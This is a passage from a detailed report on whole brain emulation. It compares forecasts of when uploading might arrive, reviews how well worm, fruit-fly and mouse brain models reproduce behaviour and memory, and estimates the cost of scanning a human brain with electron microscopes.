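djbinder models a halt as having the same chance of collapsing every month. If halts of this kind last L years on average, the chance that one survives for T years is e^(−T/L). With an average of ten years, a halt would outlast a one-year uploading project 90% of the time, a five-year project 61% of the time and a twenty-year project only 14% of the time. An average of 25 years would raise the last figure to 45%. Defenders of uploading therefore need the same thing as people who forecast it for the early 2030s, namely a short lag. Without one, they need a treaty more durable than most people would bet on.

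djbinder also used the model to ask whether anyone should pay for uploading research now. The memo gives a 10% chance that uploads would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that, if so, the great powers would agree to a halt. Spending $100 million before AGI might bring uploads forward by about nine days, since AI would soon redo most of the work, and those nine days would make the difference between success and failure about 0.3% of the time. Even if success cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the money would have reduced it by about 0.0003 points. All of these numbers are guesses, and someone who thought both 10% chances were really 50% would get an answer 25 times larger. The sum also concerns only money spent in advance. It doesn't show that uploading would be a waste of time once a halt had begun.

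Research on emulation could also do harm. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the EA Forum, a finished emulation would greatly help humanity, but a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would mainly teach people how to build better AI. Most projects that made progress would end up in that range. djbinder estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI and that $100 million is about 7% of the world's annual spending on the relevant parts of neuroscience, so $100 million would bring AGI forward by roughly a day. By that estimate an average grant would have little effect, but a project that discovered how the brain learns could have a larger one, because the update rules that an upload needs are the discovery most likely to be useful to an AI company.

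## The case that it will take several decades or more

Forecasters who put uploading decades away mostly base their estimates on neuroscience rather than AI. They look at what neuroscientists can record and map today, how fast those abilities have improved, and how much remains to be done. Their dates run from the late 2040s to the 2200s. Most of these dates are for emulating any human brain, not for uploading a particular person.

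### A date from 100,000 guesses

In 2014 Anders Sandberg, who had co-written the 2008 roadmap, tried to turn his uncertainty into a probability for each year. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumes that emulation needs four things: enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a way of scanning a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Nobody knows when any of these will be ready. So he used a Monte Carlo method, which means repeating a calculation many times with different random guesses and counting how often each answer comes up. Each run goes like this:

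1. Pick a level of detail at random, centred on the detailed electrical models that his 2008 workshop favoured. This sets the computing power needed.
2. Pick a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget in the single millions is as likely as one in the hundreds of millions.
3. Generate a future for computer prices by taking a random sample of historical data and fitting an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The hardware date is the year when the budget first buys enough computing power.
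4. Pick a year between 2014 and 2044 when industrial-scale work on brain scanning begins. Add a scanning time, typically about ten years, and a separate time for the neuroscience, which varies much more (its standard deviation is 30 years).
5. Take the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

Suppose a run gives a hardware date of 2051 and a start in 2028, with scanning taking twelve years and neuroscience thirty. Scanning is then ready in 2040 and the neuroscience in 2058. The run's answer is the latest of the three dates, 2058, so cheaper computers would not change it.

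Of the runs that reach emulation, 2.4% do so before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The 2064 figure leaves out two ways emulation could fail. In 20% of runs computers never become good enough, and Sandberg drops those runs before calculating the median. Counting them lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. He also assumes that the neuroscience problem has a solution. If brains are not computable, or if a scan cannot capture what matters, emulation will never arrive, and he sees no way to estimate the probability of that. For someone who thinks emulation has a 50% chance of being feasible at all, the model therefore implies about a 20% chance by 2064.

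The assumption about computer prices matters even more. Sandberg reran the model with an older set of price data, and then with a curve that never levels off.

| Assumption about computing costs | Runs that never get enough computing | Median date of the rest | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| Older data, levelling off | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
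| Steady exponential fall | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

In *Computing cost floor soon*, a response to an early version of the model, the economist Robin Hanson had objected to the levelling off. He argued that if costs stopped falling around 2040 and budgets never grew, it might remain cheaper for ever to make minds out of proteins than out of factory-made machines, an outcome he called "crazy implausible". The steady curve removes that possibility but delays the median by half a century, because it follows the slow long-run trend in prices and misses the faster progress after 2000.

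Schons, writing for Asimov Press, says that computer speed is no longer the main obstacle and that the hard part is collecting the data to set a model's parameters. If so, many of the runs of Sandberg's 2014 model that wait for hardware give dates that are too late. But the industrial scanning effort that Sandberg expected to begin between 2014 and 2044 is still only a proposal, so the 40% of runs that start it before 2026 start it too early. If hardware is no longer the main obstacle, the date depends mostly on the time allowed for neuroscience, which Sandberg considered the hardest part to estimate. He thought that by the time researchers learned what kind of problem it was, it would be too late to help a forecast. He advised taking the results "with a great deal of salt".

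Emulation could also arrive suddenly even if it takes decades. If hardware is the last obstacle, emulations of small animals would give years of warning before computers were powerful enough to emulate a human brain. But if neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already cheap enough to run many copies.

### Schons's dates

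Schons bases his dates on the steps that remain and his estimate of how fast costs will fall. Writing for Asimov Press, he puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Both estimates are optimistic and depend on researchers first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons. For a conservative estimate, his longer guide adds 10 to 20 years to the mouse date and 20 to 50 to the human one, which puts human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

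A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If the cost per neuron halved every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, a thousandfold fall would take twenty years. If costs fell as fast as they did for DNA sequencing, it might take less than ten years. Schons leans towards the slower rate because some of the best methods can't be used on people. For example, scientists can breed mice whose neurons glow when they fire, and open their skulls to watch.

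Schons's date also assumes large price cuts. At today's equipment prices, he thinks the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he expects the whole emulation to cost in the 2040s.

Recording living brains is the weakest part of the plan. The best optical methods can follow about a million mouse neurons, sampling each one 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second in total. Recording a whole mouse brain properly would take 14 billion readings a second, and a human brain 17.2 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that rate, it would reach the mouse figure in about 24 years and the human one in about 50. These projections are generous, because light does not reach neurons deep in a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons expects it to be centuries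 before anyone records a whole human brain, if it ever happens.

Schons hopes that researchers can record small pieces of brain, scan the same pieces, and train an AI to predict the activity from the structure. The AI could then fill in the activity of neurons that nobody had recorded. He compares this to Whisper, a program that learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. There is some evidence for this, since one study of mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength. But Schons calls the approach speculative and unproven, and estimates that it would take two to ten years to find out whether it is feasible. He knows of no more promising route, so if this one fails, the late 2040s date is probably too early.

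The update rules are another gap. Schons budgets about $100 million for emulating an insect, but for the extra experiments on how connections grow and disappear, and on chemicals that change how neurons respond, he gives only a question mark and the words "highly uncertain - no guess". If nobody can estimate the cost of this work for an insect, a date for emulating a human brain that learns is mostly guesswork.

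### A very small field

These dates also depend on how many people do the work. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 if they include people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. The Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists, and the James Webb Space Telescope more than 10,000 people. Schons puts the cost of each project at around $10 billion.

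Part of the expected delay comes from a lack of funding. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder thinks that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as the AI industry does, would bring emulation forward considerably. A sudden billion would do much less, because it takes years to hire and train people and set up laboratories.

### What other researchers say

In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, described human emulation as a matter of "when, not if" and "likely a few decades away". It expected emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish in three to eight years. The article adds little independent support because it is about Zanichelli and colleagues' report, and the two experts it names both worked on that report. Schons led it, and Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute scientist, co-wrote it.

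Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sound less certain. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* collects the views of six of them, and the three described here offer no date. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping the brain's wiring, says scientists disagree on how accurate a model has to be to count as "good enough". Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible, but points out that the promising early results rely on circuits whose purpose is already known, and for most of the brain nobody knows this. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how it could be done, "but never say never!"

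The institute says a wiring map of a mouse is another 10 to 15 years away, whereas Schons thinks a project could produce one in about five years for $100 million. The two estimates may be compatible, since he is describing what is possible if somebody pays for it.

Dobromir Rahnev, a neuroscientist at Georgia Tech, is far more pessimistic. In *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?*, he writes that he would be "shocked" if uploading worked within 100 years, though it might in 200. Unlike Schons, he is talking about copying a person, which is a harder goal and explains some of the difference between them.

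### What 312 neuroscientists expect

Individual experts may be unusual, so a survey is a better guide to what the profession thinks. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of two groups, conducted between August and October 2024. The first group had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and sent 33 replies from 273 working addresses (12.1%). The second was drawn from the abstract books of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and sent 279 replies from 3,830 (7.3%). About three quarters of those who replied finished the survey, and they were paid $75 or $20.

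Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than finer molecular detail. But they reached no clear consensus on which features a scan would have to capture to read out a memory, with answers ranging from structures about 500 nanometres across to the atomic details of single molecules.

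The survey then asked respondents to consider a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at very low temperature, and to assume that the procedure had gone perfectly. The median respondent gave a 41% probability that at least some long-term memories could in theory be decoded from such a brain. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median is more a midpoint between two groups than a common opinion. Engram researchers were less hopeful than the conference group, at 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

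A harder question was whether a preserved brain could yield a whole brain emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded that animal's own cells while it was alive. For a person, the second case would require detailed recordings before death, which current methods cannot provide.

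Finally, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of three species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date of 2125 is only approximate, because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Anyone whose real guess lay between about 2110 and 2137 would have picked 2125.

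Schons and the surveyed neuroscientists also disagree about animals with much smaller brains. He expects an emulation of a fly or a young fish by about 2034, while the median neuroscientist gives only a 10% chance of emulating a worm by 2035. Definitions explain some of this, because the survey required behaviour indistinguishable from the animal's, and no current model of a worm or fly comes near that. Schons also warns that worms are harder to record than their size suggests, because they twist so much under the microscope.

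The low response rate is a weakness, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so an interest in uploading is unlikely to have drawn people in. Some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation". The authors probably did not bias the dates later. One works for the European Biostasis Foundation and another has written a book arguing that we should abolish death, so they would presumably have welcomed earlier dates. The typical neuroscientist in this sample thinks emulation is far away but doesn't rule it out, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that only about a tenth of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10%.

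### If AI does the research

These dates may be a poor guide to a world in which AI does most of the research. Sandberg's estimate for neuroscience was a personal guess made in 2014. Survey respondents estimated "by which year there will have existed a whole brain emulation" and had to decide for themselves how much AI would help. Someone who answered 2125 while picturing laboratories like today's was estimating a century of human work, which could take far less time if AI did most of it.

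For this reason, forecasters with very different dates may agree on how long emulation would take without AGI. djbinder accepts Schons's late 2040s as a reasonable forecast without AGI, but expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and emulation a year or more after that. The two differ mainly over what AI would change. Schons's forecast is the more useful of the long ones here because he has considered AI and still rejects the short schedule. Amodei also expects uploading to lag well behind powerful AI.

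Even without superhuman AI, forecasts for neuroscience go out of date quickly. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) looks back at a 2014 book of predictions about brain research and concludes that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology". In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the mouse wiring map would take up to 17 years. Schons has cut his own estimate to about five years, and credits three advances. One is Google software that checks the tracing of neurons. The other two are new laboratory methods, swelling the tissue and tagging each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so faster progress is not confined to computing. Forecasts can also be too hopeful, as Merkle's was in 1989 for a map of the human brain.

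Schons replies that laboratory work would stay slow even with AI. Researchers need years at the bench to learn many of the techniques, specialised equipment is expensive, and experiments on human brain tissue raise ethical questions that take time to settle. New discoveries could also add work. For example, if a neuron's activity turned out to depend on hundreds of kinds of molecule instead of a few, every scan would need many more rounds of staining and imaging.

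These delays would not easily add up to several decades. By djbinder's figures, growing a batch of neurons and testing the resulting model on a mouse would take three to seven months. Even at seven months per attempt, a team could fail more than thirty times in a row and still finish within twenty years.

Tests long enough to catch slow errors in the update rules would make the reply much stronger. Running the emulation faster would not shorten them much, because the living animals in the comparison would still age at the normal rate. Ten two-year trials run one after another, first in mice and then in monkeys, would take twenty years however capable the AI was. A regulator might well insist on something like this before allowing a procedure that destroys a healthy person's brain, though a patient with a few months to live might be willing to go ahead after the first mouse trial.

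## Whether models of small brains yet copy what matters

How long uploading takes depends partly on how much of a brain a copy has to reproduce. Neuroscientists can't test that on people yet, but they can test it on animals whose brains are small enough to map. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate at Columbia University in which Sebastian Seung argued that a map of every connection could reveal how a brain perceives and remembers. J. Anthony Movshon replied that even with a complete map, nobody would understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour. Seung and his colleagues have since finished such a map for the fruit fly, and the worm's is forty years old, so there is now some evidence on the question.

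### The worm

The 1986 connectome maps the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. White and colleagues spent 15 years on it, much of that time tracing neurons by hand across printed photographs. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. An ordinary computer can easily run a model of 302 neurons, but no model meets the standard in Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. Under that standard, a simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as the real one would, and it should not drift further from the real animal over time.

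One problem is that White and colleagues assembled the map from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of the connections can differ between worms of the same age. The map therefore describes a typical worm and can't contain anything that one worm had learned.

The diagram also shows where synapses are, but not whether each one makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire (its sign), and it gives at best a rough idea of their strength. To measure a neuron's electrical behaviour directly, researchers have to cut the worm open, hold it still and record from one or a few cells at a time. They have measured only some of the worm's ion channels this way, the pores that let current through a cell's membrane. Modellers fill the gaps with values from other species, or with whatever values make the model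 behave properly.

Another gap is that no model of the worm includes neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release and that can drift past the synapse and affect distant cells. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of worm neuropeptides and receptors. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because of chemicals acting outside the synapses.

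BAAIWorm, published in 2024, is the most advanced of these models. It represents 136 of the 302 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles in a simulated world. The body's movements change what the neurons sense, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. Without its synapses or gap junctions, the simulated worm no longer moves forward properly.

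But the team checked only five of its neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the rest from similar cells. It did not measure the synapses' properties, but used an optimisation program to search for values that reproduced the activity seen in real worms. The model has one main behaviour and cannot learn, whereas a real worm learns to approach smells it has met alongside food.

Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's activity without modelling its biology. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions held up for about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. So even for the simplest nervous system anyone has mapped, both the models built from biology and the models built from data lack enough measurements. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary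 of the 2025 report, names experimental data as the main barrier for the whole field, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

Models of the fruit fly have done better. Philip Shiu and colleagues built the best-known one from the FlyWire connectome. Its neurons, about 127,400 of them, all work the same simple way, adding up their inputs, slowly leaking charge, and firing when their voltage crosses a threshold. The number of synapses in a connection determines its strength. Whether it excites or inhibits comes from software that uses the brain images to predict which chemical each neuron releases. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

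They then switched neurons on and off in the model's feeding and grooming circuits and compared the results with living flies. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that the model got 91% of 164 predictions right. A more recent check was less favourable. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) rebuilt the model with some changes, including dropping the weakest connections, and fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results and partly reproduced 3. Even so, a model this crude, with one adjustable number, gets a remarkable amount right.

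Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, kept Shiu's settings but used a newer map of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They chose 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, wrote down what would count as success, and stimulated each one. Seven passed, and pathways generally worked when they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input.

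In a living fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump partly through electrical connections called gap junctions. The map doesn't include these, so the pathway failed in the model until the team added one by hand. Other neurons steer the fly by reducing activity in the legs on one side. These failed in the model because it is silent at rest, so there was no activity to reduce.

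The team then put the network in a simulated body and had it search for 32 odour sources in nine arenas, where it reached 95% of them. A network with the same number of connections per neuron, but with the partners shuffled, reached 18%. This is good evidence that the fly's particular wiring matters, but weaker evidence that the network was navigating. The team wrote the rule that turns the body left or right by comparing the smell on each side, and the network mainly supplies a number for how attractive the odour is. When the team removed the mushroom body, where the fly's brain forms odour memories, and fixed this number at a constant value in a simpler arena, the simulated fly still reached every source.

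### Eon's fly

Eon Systems used Shiu's model too, and Shiu worked on the project. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described the result as "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", in a post that Futurism quotes. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the emulated brain's size as over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

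Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Tasting sugar or picking up virtual dust stimulates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Two of these control steering, one controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate how real flies walk, turn the commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The model also includes a visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

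Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but the brain model only chose between a few actions, and other software carried them out. Eon says that learning, hormones and changes in internal state such as hunger are largely missing, and that the work doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

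Critics wanted evidence from inside the model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the patch of activity that tracks a fly's heading by moving round a ring of neurons as the fly turns. The Carboncopies Foundation called for agreed success criteria for each kind of emulation. *The digital sphinx* replied more directly with a worm-brained fly, which walked because the layers joining its brain to its body had learned to make it walk. Lifelike walking therefore reveals very little about the brain.

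In the reviews eLife published with *The digital sphinx*, the reviewers agreed with the warning but criticised the experiment. One wanted the team to repeat it with a random or shuffled network, to show that the worm's wiring contributed nothing. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have been of some use. A third asked how anyone would recognise a bad model if they hadn't set out to build one. Minnick and colleagues' shuffled network partly answers that question, because a model that works equally well with scrambled wiring isn't using the wiring. Eon's account includes no such comparison.

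Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring can mislead too. A connectome doesn't specify how easily each kind of neuron fires or how quickly synapses change. Modellers choose these settings, often by adjusting them until the real wiring works, and then give the shuffled wiring the same settings. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) tested the effect of this on a model of a fly's mushroom body that learns 60 odours. With settings chosen to suit it, the real wiring beat a shuffled version by 0.09 on a test of memory accuracy. It won by the same margin when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only settings that fitted measurements from living flies, the real wiring lost by 0.09. At the most realistic value of one setting, it didn't learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model is missing something important.

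Some of Liu's results held under every choice of settings. For example, the circuit that tracks heading could hold a steady signal only with its real layout. Minnick and colleagues' result is also less exposed to this problem because they tuned nothing themselves, though Shiu had set his one adjustable number using the real wiring. The fly models support Seung on fast reactions such as feeding, grooming and tracking a heading, but much less on memory.

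### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and scientists have mapped only small pieces of its brain. The largest dense map, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected about 1,700 of the axons. The map is especially useful because the team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse over six days, so they have both activity and wiring from the same tissue.

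"Digital twins" of the mouse use only recorded neural activity. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in mice watching films. The network also received each mouse's gaze direction and running speed. It could predict the neurons' responses to new films, and its simulated neurons responded most strongly to the same angles and positions as the real ones. The team trained the core of the network on data from eight mice. To model a new mouse, they kept the core and retrained only the parts around it.

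This is a very good simulation of one part of the brain, but it isn't an emulation, because it doesn't include the brain's wiring. It can't show whether the mouse remembers a maze, since nobody recorded the mouse's brain in one. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of the same region, by contrast, has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, connected according to statistics from many experiments. Its parts correspond to biological ones, but it doesn't model any individual animal's cortex.

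The MICrONS data could bring the two approaches together, by testing Schons's idea that an AI could predict neurons' activity from their structure.

### Why most models freeze the synapses

BAAIWorm, Shiu's model and Eon's fly all simulate neural activity with fixed synapse strengths and no rules for changing them. A living brain changes in several ways, at different speeds.

| Process | Timescale | What a copy would lack without it |
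|---|---|---|
| Firing in response to input (forward dynamics) | Milliseconds to seconds | Any activity at all |
| Brief weakening or strengthening of a synapse after use | Fractions of a second to seconds | Normal timing, and perhaps part of its short-term memory |
| Lasting changes in synaptic strength | Minutes to hours | New memories |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Long-term learning and adaptation |

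Modellers keep the synapses fixed mainly because they don't know the rules for the slower processes. To find those rules, researchers would need to watch individual synapses change over hours or days in a working brain. The microscopes that show synapses best need dead, treated tissue, so they can image it only once. Researchers can watch living neurons repeatedly in a dish, but they stimulate them with signals much more regular than natural brain activity, so the rules they find may not apply in a brain. Keeping synapses fixed also does little harm in a model of how a fly responds to sugar, which takes less than a second.

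If long-term memories are stored mainly in lasting changes to synapses, as most of the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues think, a frozen copy of a person might remember its childhood and recognise its sister. It could also keep a few things in mind through continuing electrical activity, as the fly's ring of neurons holds a heading, but it would forget them once that activity faded. It couldn't learn a new person's name, get used to being an upload or recover from bad news. It would be worse off than the amnesic patient H.M., who could still learn new physical skills through practice, although he didn't remember practising.

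In 2026, researchers added learning to whole-brain models of the fly. Asis allowed one class of synapse to change, the 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells, which respond to odours, to the neurons that make the fly approach or avoid a smell. When punishment accompanied an odour, the learning rule weakened the synapses of the Kenyon cells that were firing. After 30 trials, the response of the "approach" neurons to that odour fell from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3, while responses to other odours changed little. The same model then learned to avoid a second odour almost as well as an untrained model would have, and kept 88% of the change from the first round of training.

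Asis acknowledges that he had to supply much of this himself. He wrote the learning rule and delivered the punishment by stimulating 12 dopamine neurons directly, because the model has no sense of pain. He also reversed the sign of 44 neurons and multiplied the strength of one class of connection by eight, since otherwise the model could not tell odours apart. Multiplying by six instead roughly halved what it learned. He set the rate of forgetting too, by programming the synapses to recover by 1% a trial, so they kept 74% of their change over a pause of 30 trials (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). He notes that the 74% is only a check on the code and is not evidence about flies.

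The choice of rule mattered most when the fly had to revise what it had learned. Under the first rule, a fly that had learned to avoid an odour got stuck after one round of training. Under a second, which strengthens synapses if the punishment comes before the odour, it unlearned and relearned the lesson four times out of four. The two rules can produce similar behaviour after one lesson and completely different behaviour by the third or fourth. An emulated person would face the same problem over thousands of lessons.

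### Missing tissue and altered molecules

People can lose a large piece of cortex to a stroke, an injury or surgery and still think, talk, know who they are and remain recognisably the same. This is the best everyday evidence that an emulation could tolerate mistakes, such as a scan that gets a few per cent of synapses wrong.

But small chemical changes can alter memory and mood. Sedatives called benzodiazepines interfere with the formation of new memories, and the antidepressants called SSRIs change how people process emotion. A night without sleep makes it harder to retain what one learned the day before. Some studies, though not all, have linked slight differences in thinking to a change in one amino acid of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. None of these alters the brain's wiring much, if at all, so an emulation built from an accurate wiring map could still think and feel differently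 from the original person.

These two kinds of evidence are compatible. A stroke removes some neurons, but the rest still follow the right rules, and patients often recover by relearning with them. A mistake in an update rule in an emulation would affect every synapse that uses it throughout the brain, for as long as the emulation ran.

Minnick and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated fly. They deleted up to a fifth of its neurons at random, and it still reached more than two of three odour sources on average. But the model also had a fault in a much smaller group, about 100 neurons that pass odour signals around. It treated their chemical synapses, which the map shows, as far too strong. As a result, 68% of Kenyon cells responded to any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and most kept firing when there was no odour.

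The fly navigated well despite this fault, so testing navigation alone would not have revealed it. But the fly couldn't learn properly. Punishment made it avoid the odour whether or not the odour had been present at the time. When the team cut the strength of those synapses to 15%, the fly learned to avoid the odour only if it had been punished while the odour was present.

People who expect uploads to tolerate errors can still reasonably reply that somebody who takes a sedative or misses a night's sleep keeps their old memories and friends, and usually recovers. An upload with slightly wrong rules might likewise be the same person, functioning less well. Whether that is good enough depends on how long the upload has to run. A copy that answers questions for ten minutes needs little besides its old memories, but one that lives for years would form most of its later self under the faulty rules.

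### A memory the animal had learned

An emulated animal that showed a memory its own brain had learned would settle a good part of this dispute. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning it, and the fruit fly is the obvious candidate, since its brain is small and biologists know roughly where its odour memories form. A convincing version of the test would go like this:

1. Choose flies at random, and teach half of them to fear odour A and half to fear odour B. Do not tell the modelling team which is which.
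2. Scan each brain and turn it into a model, using settings that the team fixed in advance on other flies.
3. Present both odours to each model and record which one it avoids.
4. Compare the answers with the training records.

A team that guessed would be right about half the time and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten flies right. The blinding matters because someone who knew the answer could adjust the settings until the model produced it. None of the fly models described so far could pass this test, because none was made from a trained animal; Asis's fly was trained only as a simulation.

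A memory is hard to detect in a scan. In Asis's model, a lesson strong enough to nearly silence the approach neurons weakened the changeable synapses by an average of only 1.5%, measured after the pause. Most of that change would be in the synapses of the few per cent of Kenyon cells that respond to the odour. Current maps have much larger errors. In the one that Minnick and colleagues used, software found about 37 outgoing contacts for each Kenyon cell, whereas an earlier map had about 200. An error that size in the synapses that store the fly's memories could easily hide the effect of a lesson.

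The change that learning makes to a synapse may not be visible in electron microscope images. If the synapse shrinks, careful measurement could detect the difference. If it only loses some of its receptor proteins, the team would need expansion microscopy with tags for those proteins. Scanning some of the trained flies with each method would show which one is enough and help decide what a human scan has to record.

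A pass would show that a scan can capture at least one simple memory. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the fault could lie in the scan, the model or the training. Recording each fly's Kenyon cells and output neurons before scanning would help the team tell these apart, since it could check whether the model's neurons behaved like the living ones.

The test would not show whether the emulation's update rules were right, because the fly would have learned the lesson before the scan. To check the rules, the team would have to teach the emulation and living flies the same new lessons, then compare how quickly they learned and forgot over several days. Some lessons should contradict earlier ones, because such lessons exposed the difference between Asis's two rules.

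Flies also have something like personalities. Even genetically identical flies differ in their habits, and some prefer to turn left or right for days. A team could measure this preference before scanning and check whether the emulation shared it. That would be a harder test than the odour one, because the team wouldn't know where in the brain to look.

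## What scanning and running a human brain would cost

Tests on flies might settle what a scan has to record, but a human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's. Somebody would have to pay for the scan, the tracing of the neurons in it, and the computers that run the emulation.

Most of the published figures come from two documents. Zanichelli and colleagues collected the speeds and prices of existing machines from papers and interviews. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder scales many of these up to a human brain, with Claude's help. Zanichelli and colleagues also used AI, but they checked its output against their sources, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of their report. Their figures are a good guide to what today's equipment can do. djbinder's estimates are rough,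 and more useful for judging whether a project would cost billions or trillions of dollars.

### Why the scan needs such fine detail

To map a brain's connections, software has to follow every branch of every neuron. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. If each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) were 50 nanometres wide, a thin axon would be only one voxel wide, and two axons lying side by side would often blur into one. Researchers therefore want voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres, and djbinder chooses roughly 15. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart.

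Extra detail is expensive because the number of voxels grows with the cube of the resolution. A scan of a human brain at 10 nanometres would have about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels, 3.4 times as many as one at 15.

### Electron microscopes

Technicians prepare tissue for an electron microscope by staining it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes the cell membranes stand out, and cutting it into very thin sections. The microscope sweeps a beam of electrons over each section and builds an image from the electrons that scatter back. The fastest microscopes use 91 beams at once and can image 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but they average only 100 to 200 million because operators have to change samples and make repairs.

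The calculation for a human brain starts with a mouse:

1. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres.
2. At 200 million voxels a second, one microscope would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years. Twenty microscopes would need four years.
3. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

djbinder writes as if twenty microscopes had already scanned a mouse in four years. Zanichelli and colleagues gave this as a projection, and nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain in this detail. They also cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for a decade on a human brain, or 300,000 microscope-years.

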